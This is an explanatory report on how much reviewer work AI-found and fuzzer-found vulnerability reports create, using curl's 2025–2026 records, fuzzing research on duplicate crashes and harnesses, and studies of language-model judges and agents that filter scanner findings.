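| March to May 2026 | Twice the 2025 rate, or more than one a day by May | 15 to 16% in April |
| November 2026 | 45 in one batch from Anthropic | 11.1% |

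The November figure covers only one batch from one tool. In the week to November 21, curl received eight new reports and the team confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*.

curl is also only one project, and an unusual one. Its maintainers have tested and audited the code for decades, so the easy bugs are mostly gone. When Stenberg asked on social media whether others saw the same trend, people from more than 25 projects said they did, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. He calls the poll unscientific, and it gives no shares of confirmed reports to compare with curl's.

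### Why accurate reports made more work

The curl team read 20 reports for each vulnerability when 5% of reports identified one, and six or seven when the share was 15 or 16%. If each report had taken as long to review as before, the team would have found about three times as many vulnerabilities per hour. But in *The pressure*, Stenberg describes the load in May 2026 as greater than anything the project had experienced in almost thirty years.

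One reason was that reports were by then arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Finding more real bugs per hour of review does not shorten the queue if reports arrive faster than the team can review them. Stenberg worked on reports almost every day because the backlog grew whenever the team fell behind.

The reports also took longer to assess. In September 2025, the team quickly dismissed most reports because they did not identify a security problem (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). A year later, Stenberg wrote in the talk slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each issue took hours to days to assess and that better reports take more time.

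The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The September 2025 account also gives a range of hours to several days for assessing a report. Two months earlier, Stenberg had estimated that each report occupied three or four people, perhaps for 30 minutes and sometimes for as long as three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per vulnerability at 5% precision, so even reports that were quick to dismiss took a lot of time in total.

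Some false reports were slow to dismiss. In May 2025 somebody reported a flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. The function it blamed did not exist and the debugger output was fake, but Stenberg spent far too much time on it. In the last week of December, nine reports arrived and the team confirmed one. Some of the nine took a long time to debunk, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, and one report was 736 lines long.

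In 2026 reviewers were less often able to end an investigation early. When a report describes a fault in a function that does not exist, a reviewer can stop after searching for the function. If the fault is real, the reviewer has to work out whether an attacker could trigger it and what harm would follow. Even if an attacker could do no harm with it, the team still has a bug to fix. If it is a vulnerability, the team has to write a patch, identify the affected versions, publish a notice for users and discuss all of this with the reporter. According to the slides, the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

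Long reports take more time to review. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in an AI's explanation. Duplicate reports also add to review time, and they are now very detailed.

"Hours to days" is too vague to calculate how many vulnerabilities curl's team found per hour of review in 2026. But the number of reports per vulnerability fell to about a third of what it was in 2025, so the team found more per hour than in 2025 unless the average report took more than about three times as long to assess.

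The total number of vulnerabilities found rose. In the first half of 2025, curl received two reports a week and about 5% of them were real, which came to about one vulnerability every ten weeks. In May 2026, about halfway through an eight-week release cycle, the team already had twelve waiting for publication. At least one came from a scan that Stenberg had agreed to, not from an outside reporter. By June the team expected to publish more vulnerabilities in six months than in the previous three years combined. In October a single release fixed 22 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

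The curl maintainers' work was more productive in 2026 but harder to sustain. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever and worried about the rest of the team.

### How curl tried to reduce the load

Before it stopped paying for reports, curl tried to discourage bad ones in other ways. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. HackerOne's reputation scores had the same weakness, since a newcomer has little reputation to lose. Publicly shaming reporters worked somewhat. Stenberg also considered a refundable fee, similar to the deposits that some platforms now charge, but he thought it hostile for an open project, and curl had no way to handle the payments.

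Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* on January 26 that curl would stop paying rewards at the end of the month. By July 2025, curl had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities.

It is hard to tell what difference ending the bounty made, because curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. In early February Stenberg thought that dropping the rewards might not matter much. Three weeks later the flow of reports had fallen substantially, but Stenberg (2026) wondered in *curl security moves again* whether the move to GitHub was part of the reason. GitHub turned out to be unsuitable, partly because the team could not publish rejected reports there or label them for its statistics. On March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

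The reports then returned in greater numbers than before, so payment wasn't necessary to attract so many. Removing it may have helped improve their quality by giving people less reason to submit guesses, but AI tools were also getting better over the same months, and curl's record isn't enough to separate the two effects.

curl next stopped accepting vulnerability reports from July 1 until August 3, 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg wrote in the announcement that if an emergency came up during the pause, "then we get to read about it in August."

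The maintainers felt relieved within days. They went back to features and code reviews they had neglected, and some took holidays. One report reached Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. No emergency came up, and no worried company bought a support contract to cover the month. Stenberg thought it unlikely that attackers had gained an advantage, but said it was too early to know.

The pause could have delayed the response to a serious report. On September 15, six weeks after the pause ended, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. A malicious server could use it to run code on a user's machine, though only under conditions that the team considers extremely difficult to meet. It was the first flaw the team had rated high severity since 2023. The team confirmed it within hours and released the next version two weeks early. If Tong had sent the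 report in early July, it could have gone unread for a month.

In October the load rose again. About ten reports a day arrived over one weekend and the days that followed, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The team decided that from October 26 people must report low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities on curl's public issue list, and only high- or critical-severity ones would stay private. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity.

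Projects usually keep vulnerabilities secret until a fix is ready, because attackers can read a public list too. Stenberg accepts that the rule gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. In return, anyone can help assess a report, write the fix or check it. He expected more people to share the work, but did not expect each report to need less of it.

A month later, volunteers were picking up issues from the list and proposing fixes. Reclassifying a report as an ordinary bug had also become easier, since the report was already on the list where curl handles bugs. But Stenberg was spending more time than before reviewing the volunteers' work, and many of the new contributors were also using AI. Shortly before the rule took effect, curl had cut the number of proposed changes each person could have open at once to two.

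### When is a bug a vulnerability?

How far precision recovered at curl depends on whether ordinary bugs count as correct findings. A bug is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it, but deciding that takes judgement, because many bugs could harm somebody if enough unlikely things happened first.

*Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how curl labels reports of possible vulnerabilities. Every report starts as ASSESS. The maintainers change the label to LOW or MEDIUM if they confirm a minor vulnerability, and to NONE if they find no security risk or one too small to count as LOW. They treat anything marked NONE as "just a bug". Anyone who disagrees can argue for a different label.

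A dispute from before the labels existed shows how fine the distinction between a bug and a vulnerability can be. A bug in how curl checks a server's certificate meant that, in rare cases, it could accept the wrong server. This could happen only if the server's name began with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow, so in practice an attacker would need access to the user's own machine. The team fixed the bug in December 2025 but did not call it a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles disputes about CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June 2026, then agreed with curl.

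Each new CVE leads security teams around the world to update their copies of curl, so Stenberg argues that publishing one for a flaw nobody will ever trigger wastes a lot of their time.

Even the same reviewer can change their mind. On one Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was just a bug (*[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*). Other reports that month pointed to behaviour that curl's documentation left unclear (*[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*). Rewriting the documentation helps users, but these reports did not correctly identify vulnerabilities.

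The curl maintainers became stricter during 2026 about what they counted as a vulnerability. AI tools were trying strange combinations of curl's many options and reporting every oddity as a security problem. In October Stenberg wrote that he wanted to reject more of these reports if the problems did not harm any users. By November the maintainers were marking more of the least likely problems as NONE than before, so the 11.1% in November is not directly comparable with the 15 to 16% in April.

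The flood of reports was one reason curl's maintainers raised the bar for accepting them. When overloaded reviewers also decide what counts as correct, volume can reduce measured precision even if the tools haven't changed. The maintainers have an incentive to choose NONE because it saves them from writing a public notice. Their discretion has limits, however. They discussed dismissing every LOW finding, but another organisation could then issue the CVE on appeal. Since October, outsiders have also been able to challenge the labels on minor reports in public.

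### Forty-five claims from one scanner

Tong had found the serious flaw in September with OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. This persuaded Stenberg that curl should enrol (*[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*). On November 5 the project received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. The scanner also reported 23 findings that it classed as ordinary bugs.

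Stenberg (2026) reports the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers accepted five of the 45 (11.1%) as vulnerabilities, all of which they rated low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have created the vulnerability it described.

Precision was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if every real bug counts. Anthropic's published figure of 94.2% uses the broader definition, and curl's verdict is close to it. The same choice changes how the scanner compares with earlier sources:

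| Source | Claimed vulnerabilities | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty reports, 2019 to 2025 | 520 | 78 (15%) | 104 (20%) | 338 (65%) |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 3 (60%) |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

If only vulnerabilities count as right, OSS-Scanner did worse than the people who sent reports during the bounty, but if ordinary bugs count too, it did far better, with 91% against 35%. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports had described ordinary bugs. Adding the 15 to 16% that were vulnerabilities in spring gives nearly 60%, so reports in 2026 were mostly right only if ordinary bugs are counted. Stenberg concludes that OSS-Scanner produced high-quality reports but classified bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily.

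In May, Mythos, an Anthropic model, had also been much better at finding faults than at judging whether they threatened security. Someone with access to it scanned curl's code and sent Stenberg the report, which listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was just a bug. Five claims are too few for a meaningful percentage, but the report also described about twenty bugs without calling them vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false.

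In June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* reports that this produced a list of 22 issues. The team confirmed one as a vulnerability, and the rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. The email does not give the number that the engineer had claimed as vulnerabilities, so one in 22 can't be compared with the other two precision figures.

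An older scan had much lower precision but found more real problems because it reported far more potential issues. In October 2025 the team finished checking 809 potential issues from the AI tools ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real problems that it fixed, according to *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. This 15% includes bugs of every kind, so the comparable figure for OSS-Scanner is 91%, its precision by the broad definition. But 15% of 809 is about 120 problems, almost three times the 41 from OSS-Scanner, though the team had to read 18 times as many findings to get them. The comparison is not entirely fair to OSS-Scanner, because the team had already fixed many of the easier bugs after earlier scans.

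OSS-Scanner's batch still took work to handle, despite its higher precision. Stenberg entered the findings on the public list using scripts and a lot of manual work, and spread them over several days to soften the effect on the team. Each finding came with a reproducer that could show a fault existed, but the maintainers still had to decide whether it was a security problem. Many findings also came with a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study a long report and write the fix. By November 18, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

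Most of these bugs had never caused a user problems. Stenberg was glad to have them fixed but thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. On December 5, Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* reported another 25 findings from the scanner, all low severity. The team already had 19 vulnerabilities to publish with its next release, so it put off reading the new findings until after that release.

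## What does fuzzing show about tools whose findings prove themselves?

Even with OSS-Scanner's reproducers, curl's maintainers still had plenty of work. Developers who use fuzzing have been in this position for much longer. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, and most of its reports include an input that makes the program fail. Fuzzing records therefore show how much work remains when developers rarely need to ask whether a failure really happened.

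### How a fuzzer produces its evidence

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes the loop that most modern fuzzers follow. A fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, such as image files for a program that opens images. It picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the run does something interesting, such as reaching code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps the new input and changes it further. Over time the inputs reach deeper parts of the program, even though the fuzzer has no information about what the program is for.

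When the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input that caused the crash. A developer can run the program on it again, watch it fail, and later use the same input to test the fix. Many developers also build the program with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stop it as soon as it misuses memory. Without these checks, the program might keep running with no sign of the error.

OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that started in 2016, continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) describe its false-positive rate as near zero, and the rate for AI agents that scan code without fuzzing as often high. They both work for Google and give no figures for either kind of tool.

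Some crashes do not happen again when a developer reruns the input, because they depend on timing or on what was left in the computer's memory. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 13% of OSS-Fuzz reports were unreproducible. In the paper's own data, the share of reproducible reports in a typical project was about 99% for Rust, 90% for C++ and 50% for Go. Bugs without reproducers are "way less likely to be triaged and fixed", according to *reporting kernel bugs*, the guidance that accompanies syzkaller, a widely used fuzzer for operating systems.

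### 57,142 crashes and nine bugs

A fuzzer can trigger the same bug thousands of times with slightly different inputs. Klees and colleagues measured how much this inflates bug counts. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small programmers' utility, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that the fuzzers had classed as unique. Developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 successive versions of the program and ran every input on each one. If two inputs stopped crashing at the same fix, the researchers counted them as the same bug. They also read the fixes and split one that had repaired several bugs.

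Nearly all the inputs traced back to nine bugs, an average of more than 6,000 "unique" crashes per bug. The fuzzers counted a crash as new if the program reached it by a slightly different path through its code, and many paths can lead to the same bug.

A common alternative is to compare stack traces, which list the functions that were running when the program crashed. If the last few functions are the same, the tool assumes the bug is the same. This reduced the 57,142 crashes to 595 groups, which is still 66 groups per bug. About 16% of the groups also mixed crashes from different bugs, so a reviewer who looked at one crash from each group could have missed a bug. One of the nine bugs had only two crashing inputs, and both fell into groups that also contained crashes from other bugs.

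Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes for each group (an invented figure). Reviewing the 595 groups would take about 50 hours and find at most nine bugs, or 0.18 an hour. If each group matched exactly one bug and no two groups shared a bug, there would be only nine groups, and reviewing them would take 45 minutes. Precision is close to 100% in both cases, because every crash is a real failure of the program. Reading crashes at random wouldn't help much, since three of the nine bugs caused 98% of them.

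The inflated counts can also mislead people choosing between tools. In the experiment, AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, the other fuzzer tested, but only slightly more bugs per run, and the difference in bugs could have been due to chance. Most of the 32 papers that Klees and colleagues reviewed compared fuzzers by counting crashes. The experiment covered only one program, so the ratio of 6,000 to one may not apply to others.

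*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, describes more elaborate ways to group crashes. Some tools compute two labels for each stack trace, one coarse and one fine, and others trace the bad data backwards from the crash. Grouping remains difficult in practice, as shown by the records of syzbot, a Google system that has fuzzed the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, since 2017. While a bug is open, syzbot merges similar-looking crashes into it, according to syzkaller's documentation. On syzbot's list of fixed bugs, some entries represent a single crash and one represents 423,169.

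Entries on the list don't always correspond to single bugs. At least six of them, all about tasks that hang, share one patch. Another entry needed nine patches because nine file systems had to be corrected. Even an entry with a reproducer may not correspond to a single bug, since one reproducer can trigger several unrelated bugs, as syzbot's developers explained in a conference talk, *Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing* (2023).

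### When the test itself is at fault

A fuzzer cannot run a software library directly, because a library is a collection of functions for other programs to use. Somebody has to write a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's input to the library. If the harness calls the functions in the wrong order or fails to release memory, the program can crash even though the library is fine. Anybody can reproduce such a crash, and the sanitizer's output looks genuine, but the finding is a false positive.

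Language models can now write harnesses cheaply, which makes this problem more common. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, present an AI agent called QuartetFuzz that writes harnesses and tries to break them before using them. They also collect figures from earlier tools:

| Tool | Uses a language model | Share of crashes that were false |
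|---|---|---|
| PromeFuzz | Yes | 97%, or 10% after a second model filtered them |
| CKGFuzzer | Yes | 84% |
| QuartetFuzz | Yes | 54% before its own triage |
| NEXZZER | No | 94% before filtering |
| Hopper | No | 51% |

These tools ran on different libraries, so their figures can't be used to rank them. The figures do show that a harness generator can have very low precision even though every crash is repeatable. At PromeFuzz's unfiltered rate, a reviewer would see about 36 false crashes for each real one. Rejecting those 36 would take 18 hours at 30 minutes each, the time used in the earlier invented examples.

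QuartetFuzz's harnesses for 23 projects produced 81 crashes. The agent attributed 44 to its own harnesses and corrected them, and the researchers reported the other 37 to the projects. Rerunning some harnesses with better starting inputs found five more bugs, which brought the total to 42 reports. Maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected two. Sheng and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 4.8%, which counts the 11 unanswered reports as correct. The rate is 6.5% among the 31 answered reports, and it would be 31% if maintainers rejected all 11 of the others. The unanswered reports all went to projects that had not agreed in advance to work with the researchers.

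People make mistakes in harnesses too. Sheng and colleagues used the agent to audit 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was already running, most of them written by experienced developers. It flagged 53 problems, and maintainers had confirmed 45 of them. Fourteen of the flawed harnesses produced false crashes, and others hid real ones. After the researchers corrected the order of calls in a harness for OpenSSL, an encryption library, the fuzzer hit a memory error that had been in the code for more than 25 years. A bad harness can therefore lower recall as well as precision, and reviewers get no report of the bugs it hides.

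Maintainers have become wary of such tools. Sheng and colleagues asked 50 OSS-Fuzz projects to work with them on AI-generated harnesses, and 29 never replied. The other responses ranged from welcoming to outright refusal. Their main concern was that earlier automated tools had sent them many convincing reports of crashes that the harness had caused.

### Real bugs with little effect on security

OSS-Fuzz labels each bug it finds as either an ordinary bug or a vulnerability. Shirai and colleagues examined 61,444 bugs from 559 projects and found that about 23% were labeled vulnerabilities. The share was 46% for Java projects, though nearly all of those vulnerabilities were of medium severity, and below 10% for Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. OSS-Fuzz assigns these labels by its own rules, so maintainers might accept more or fewer bugs as vulnerabilities.

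As with OSS-Scanner at curl, precision depends on which findings count as correct. The near-zero false-positive rate that Kilian and Ingram describe implies a precision close to 100% if every real bug counts, but precision is at most about 23% if only bugs with the vulnerability label count.

By May 2017, OSS-Fuzz had also reported more than 300 cases in which a program took too long or ran out of memory. Google (2017) noted that not every project treated these as bugs, but developers fixed about three quarters of them. One reason to fix them is that a program that keeps failing at the same point may never reach the code beyond it, which could contain worse bugs.

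Linux developers disagree about how far this argument applies. In a July 2026 email thread, *Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, Theodore Tso wrote that the syzbot bugs he sees require root privileges, meaning full control of the machine, or a deliberately corrupted disk image that the user has not checked. An attacker who already has root privileges gains little from another bug. Tso thought the kernel's quality might improve if syzbot let developers be more selective about which bugs to fix. Tetsuo Handa replied that one minor bug can keep syzbot from finding critical bugs in other parts of the kernel. Handa also saw developers losing interest in fixing the bugs it finds.

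A minor bug is worth fixing if it blocks the fuzzer, but otherwise it may not be worth a maintainer's time. Both kinds count equally toward precision and the number of confirmed bugs.

### Why more machines find few new bugs

Fuzzing is mostly automated, so a project might hope to find more bugs by renting more machines. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied the effect of adding machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. On 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, they recorded how long each run took to trigger one. On the others, they recorded crashes or how much of the code the fuzzer had reached.

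The study treated a "machine" as a unit of speed instead of running thousands of real ones. It represented two machines by halving all the recorded times and 512 machines by dividing the times by 512. This assumes that the machines share everything they learn without any overhead, so real machines would do somewhat worse.

Finding the same bugs sooner turned out to be cheap. With 512 machines, the time needed to expose the same vulnerabilities as one machine fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than a minute. Finding additional bugs in the same time was expensive. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new bugs. If B(m) is the number of bugs that m machines find in a fixed time, the relation is approximately

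B(m) = B(1) + k log₂ m

where k is the number of new bugs per doubling. To find one new bug after another at a steady rate, a project therefore needs exponentially more machines.

Böhme and Falk explain this with a simple model in which a fuzzer draws inputs at random. Suppose that each input has a probability pᵢ of triggering bug i. The chance that n inputs all miss the bug is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of different bugs after n inputs is

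S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

The fuzzer finds the common bugs early. After that, most of its crashes are repeats, and very few inputs trigger the remaining bugs.

As an invented example, imagine a program with five bugs. One input in 1,000 triggers the most common, and each of the others is ten times rarer than the one before, down to one in 10 million:

| Inputs tried | Expected crashes | Expected different bugs | Crashes per bug |
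|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 111 | 2.7 | 41 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,111 | 3.7 | about 300 |

Ten times as much fuzzing finds one more bug but produces ten times as many crashes. If reviewers had to look at every crash, they would find fewer and fewer new bugs per hour, even though every crash was genuine. Grouping the crashes well prevents this. So does fixing bugs promptly, because a fixed bug can't produce more duplicates.

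Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* divides the cost of fuzzing into one-off setup, each round of fuzzing, and the management of each bug. In Böhme and Falk's model, only the computing needed to find each new bug has to rise. A rare bug may take a million times as long to find as a common one without taking any longer to review.

The data fit the logarithmic relation closely for most programs, though not all. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did. For libxml2, which parses XML, progress unexpectedly sped up partway through.

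The result also limits what an attacker can do with the same fuzzer. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google increases its fuzzing a hundredfold for a month and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. They estimate that an attacker with twice as many machines as Google would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug within a month.

All this assumes the same fuzzer running on the same program. New code brings new bugs, some of them easy to find. Shirai and colleagues cite a study of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs, 77% of which were introduced by recent code changes. Improving the test can also uncover bugs. Sheng and colleagues took 14 harnesses that had not produced a crash and gave them more suitable starting inputs, such as valid web requests for a web server. This uncovered five bugs for about $500 in language-model fees. They found no new memory errors when they instead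 wrote 25 more harnesses for parts of the code they had ranked as less dangerous.

### What OSS-Fuzz and syzbot have left open

By June 15, 2025, OSS-Fuzz had filed 68,495 reports. Projects had closed 63,652 (93%), either by fixing the bug or by deciding not to, and 4,843 were still open. In the earlier studies that Shirai and colleagues summarise, the median time from detection to fix was between two and about five days. That is elapsed time, not hours of work, but it is fast for projects that often rely on volunteers.

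Projects had closed or fixed a much smaller share of the AI-found bugs in Anthropic's tally than of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found. The two records are hard to compare, because OSS-Fuzz has had nine years to build up its total, and its users choose to take part, write their own harnesses and expect the reports.

Kilian and Ingram nevertheless acknowledge that finding more vulnerabilities gives maintainers more to do. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has been able to pass memory-safety bugs in C and C++ programs to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system tests whether the patch stops the crash without breaking anything else. Google's engineers also review the patches before maintainers see them, at least during the trial phase. This review moves some of the human work to Google, and a project may still refuse patches written by AI.

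The Linux kernel has had a backlog of fuzzing reports for years. In June 2019 a developer published *Open syzbot reports by kernel subsystem*, which grouped about 500 open reports by the part of the kernel they concerned. Developers could not easily tell which to fix first, so a script ranked the reports by factors such as how recently the crash had happened and whether there was a reproducer.

syzbot now sends monthly summaries for each part of the kernel. syzbot's *Monthly bpf report (Jul 2026)* covers the part that runs small programs inside the kernel. It lists 330 fixed bugs, 11 open ones and six of low priority. In the previous 31 days, syzbot had found no new bugs there and developers had fixed none. One of the open bugs had occurred 1,211 times and had a reproducer, so the lack of a fix was not due to a lack of evidence.

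The number of open reports can also fall without anybody fixing a bug. Syzkaller's bug mailing list shows that syzbot closes some reports as obsolete when there has been no recent activity and the reproducers no longer work. The bug may have disappeared when somebody changed the code for another reason, or it may still be there but need a different input to trigger it.

### How far the lessons apply to AI agents

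The duplicate problem that Klees and colleagues measured also affects counts of agents' findings. It may be harder to solve there, because two reports can describe the same fault in different words and may have no stack traces to compare. Klees and colleagues checked whether one fix stopped both failures. That test also works for agents' findings that have reproducers, but only after somebody has written the fix, which is too late to save a reviewer from reading both reports.

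An agent that writes its own reproducer can misuse the code in the same way as a model that writes a harness, for example by passing a function values that no real program would give it. Reviewers therefore need to read the reproducer as well as run it.

It is less clear that the exponential growth in effort applies to agents. A fuzzer has to find the right input by chance, while an agent can read the code and go straight to a suspicious function. An agent might easily find a bug that would take a fuzzer years, so the hardest bugs for one tool need not be the hardest for the other. But repeated runs of the same agent on the same code probably find fewer new bugs each time, since the most noticeable ones will keep coming up. The duplicate reports on the Linux security list fit this pattern. Böhme and Falk measured only fuzzers, so we can't tell from their figures how quickly this happens with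 agents.

The biggest difference is that many of the faults agents look for do not cause a crash. The wolfSSL flaw in Anthropic's tally let a program accept a forged certificate and carry on normally. A website that doesn't check permissions can send one customer's records to another without any error. A fuzzer would miss both unless it had a way to recognise the wrong result. This is sometimes possible. Arithmetic has a correct answer to compare with, and Google reported in 2017 that OSS-Fuzz had helped find an arithmetic error in OpenSSL.

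Whether a permissions finding is a real fault depends on what the developers intended. A script can prove that one customer opened another's file, but not that the website was supposed to prevent it, since the two may share an account. The reviewer has to consult the documentation or ask whoever designed the feature, as curl's team did when Mythos reported behaviour that the documentation already explained. A fuzzer's crash usually shows that there is a fault, but with findings like these the reviewer still has to determine whether there is one.

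A fuzzer's near-zero false-positive rate is partly a result of looking only for failures that a machine can recognise. The forged certificates and missing permission checks that it misses lower its recall but not its precision. An agent that looks for those faults as well as crashes will probably have lower precision than a fuzzer, even if it finds crashes equally well. Reporting precision separately for findings with and without a crash would make the comparison fairer.

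## Can automatic checks raise precision without losing real findings?

An automatic check filters a tool's findings before people review them. It may run the evidence again, get a verdict from a second language model, have several models debate the finding, or use conventional program analysis to work out whether the fault can occur. In most published tests, checks raise precision, often by a lot. In most tests they also reject some real findings. Across the tests, the losses range from none of 40 real findings to two in three.

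A check's performance depends on the share of real findings it keeps and the share of false findings it removes. If a tool reports 100 findings, of which 20 are real, and a check keeps 80% of the real ones and removes 90% of the false ones, 16 real and 8 false findings remain. Precision rises from 20% to 67%, but the check has discarded four of the 20 real findings. Reviewers would not notice this loss because they never see what the check rejects. To measure it, somebody has to label the rejected findings too.

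### What extra precision costs in missed faults

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this labelling by hand in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that people install to give an AI agent a new ability. A conventional scanner flagged 848 skills in a public registry for flaws that could let an attacker run code on the user's machine. The researchers read all 848 and confirmed 315 (37.1%). They also tested three automatic checks that might have replaced this manual review.

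One was a simple filter that drops a few patterns known to be harmless, such as commands built from fixed system values. The other two used a language model as a judge, which saw either the lines around the suspicious command or the whole function. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Check | Precision | Real findings kept | False findings left | Real faults lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
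| None | 37.1% | 315 | 533 | 0 |
| Simple filter | 41.9% | 314 | 435 | 1 |
| Model, nearby lines | 60.0% | 285 | 190 | 30 |
| Model, whole function | 66.5% | 200 | 101 | 115 |

The simple filter removed about 98 false findings and lost one real fault. The nearby-lines judge removed about 11 false findings for each real one it lost. Showing the judge the whole function removed another 89 false findings but lost another 85 real ones. Deleting the same number of findings at random from the nearby-lines list would have lost about 104 real ones, so the extra deletions, which raised precision by 6.5 points, were only a little better than chance. The extra code made the judge stricter but not more accurate, as the two judges were right in 74% and 75% of cases.

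Using the earlier invented times of 60 minutes to confirm a real finding and 30 to reject a false one, reviewers would confirm 0.59 real findings an hour with the simple filter, 0.75 with the nearby-lines judge and 0.80 with the whole-function judge. The whole-function judge is the strictest, and reviewers would finish its list after about 250 hours. A team with more than about 270 hours would confirm more real findings with the nearby-lines judge, and a team with more than about 480 hours would do better with the simple filter alone.

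When real faults are rare, a judge can remove many more false findings for each real one it loses. The scanner also flagged 433 skills for printing passwords or other credentials where the agent could read them, but only 22 did. The judge raised precision from 5% to between 81% and 89%, which would leave reviewers about 20 findings to read instead of 433. It missed five or six of the 22 leaks, a larger share of real faults than the nearby-lines judge lost in the code test, but it removed roughly 70 to 80 false findings for each leak it missed.

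Some of the judge's apparent errors may be differences of definition. A second researcher independently labelled the 848 code findings, and the two researchers often disagreed about whether an attacker could control a particular setting. Li and colleagues decided that no automatic check was good enough to replace their own reading, which was reasonable for a study that needed exact counts.

### Checkers that can open other files

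An agent can open other files, search for where a value was set, and do arithmetic before it gives a verdict, whereas a judge that answers a single prompt has only the code in that prompt. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three agent frameworks, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each running on three language models.

Their largest test used 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a deliberate vulnerability. Together, four conventional scanners flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 harmless programs. One of these stores text from the user in a table under one name, then builds a command with a fixed, safe value stored in the same table under another name. Scanners that treat the table as a single object flag this program, but an agent that tracks the two names separately can dismiss the alarm.

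SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 did best, cutting the share of harmless programs still flagged from 98.3% to 6.3%. The same model without agent tools cut it to 23.0%. But when Xiong and Zhang gave the agent the vulnerable programs, it dismissed 314 of the 1,411 it finished, or 22%.

The losses depended on the type of fault. The agent dismissed 1% of the SQL injection flaws, in which a user's text can change a database command, but 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws. The agent can check for injection by tracing a user's text through the code, but judging whether an encryption method is too weak requires outside knowledge and an understanding of what the program is for. The agent often treated encryption alarms as advice about good practice. A team could therefore let an agent reject injection alarms and send every encryption alarm to a person.

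Xiong and Zhang also tried the agents on 50 alarms from real Java projects, of which 31 were false and 19 real. Some runs did not finish, so the totals below vary:

| Model and agent | False alarms removed | Real findings lost | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 | 63% |
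| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 | 50% |

The paper's abstract highlights that the best configuration identified 93.3% of false alarms. That configuration, the GPT-5 row, also discarded two thirds of the real findings. The numbers are small and the models date from 2025, but the order of the rows is a reason not to choose a filter by precision alone.

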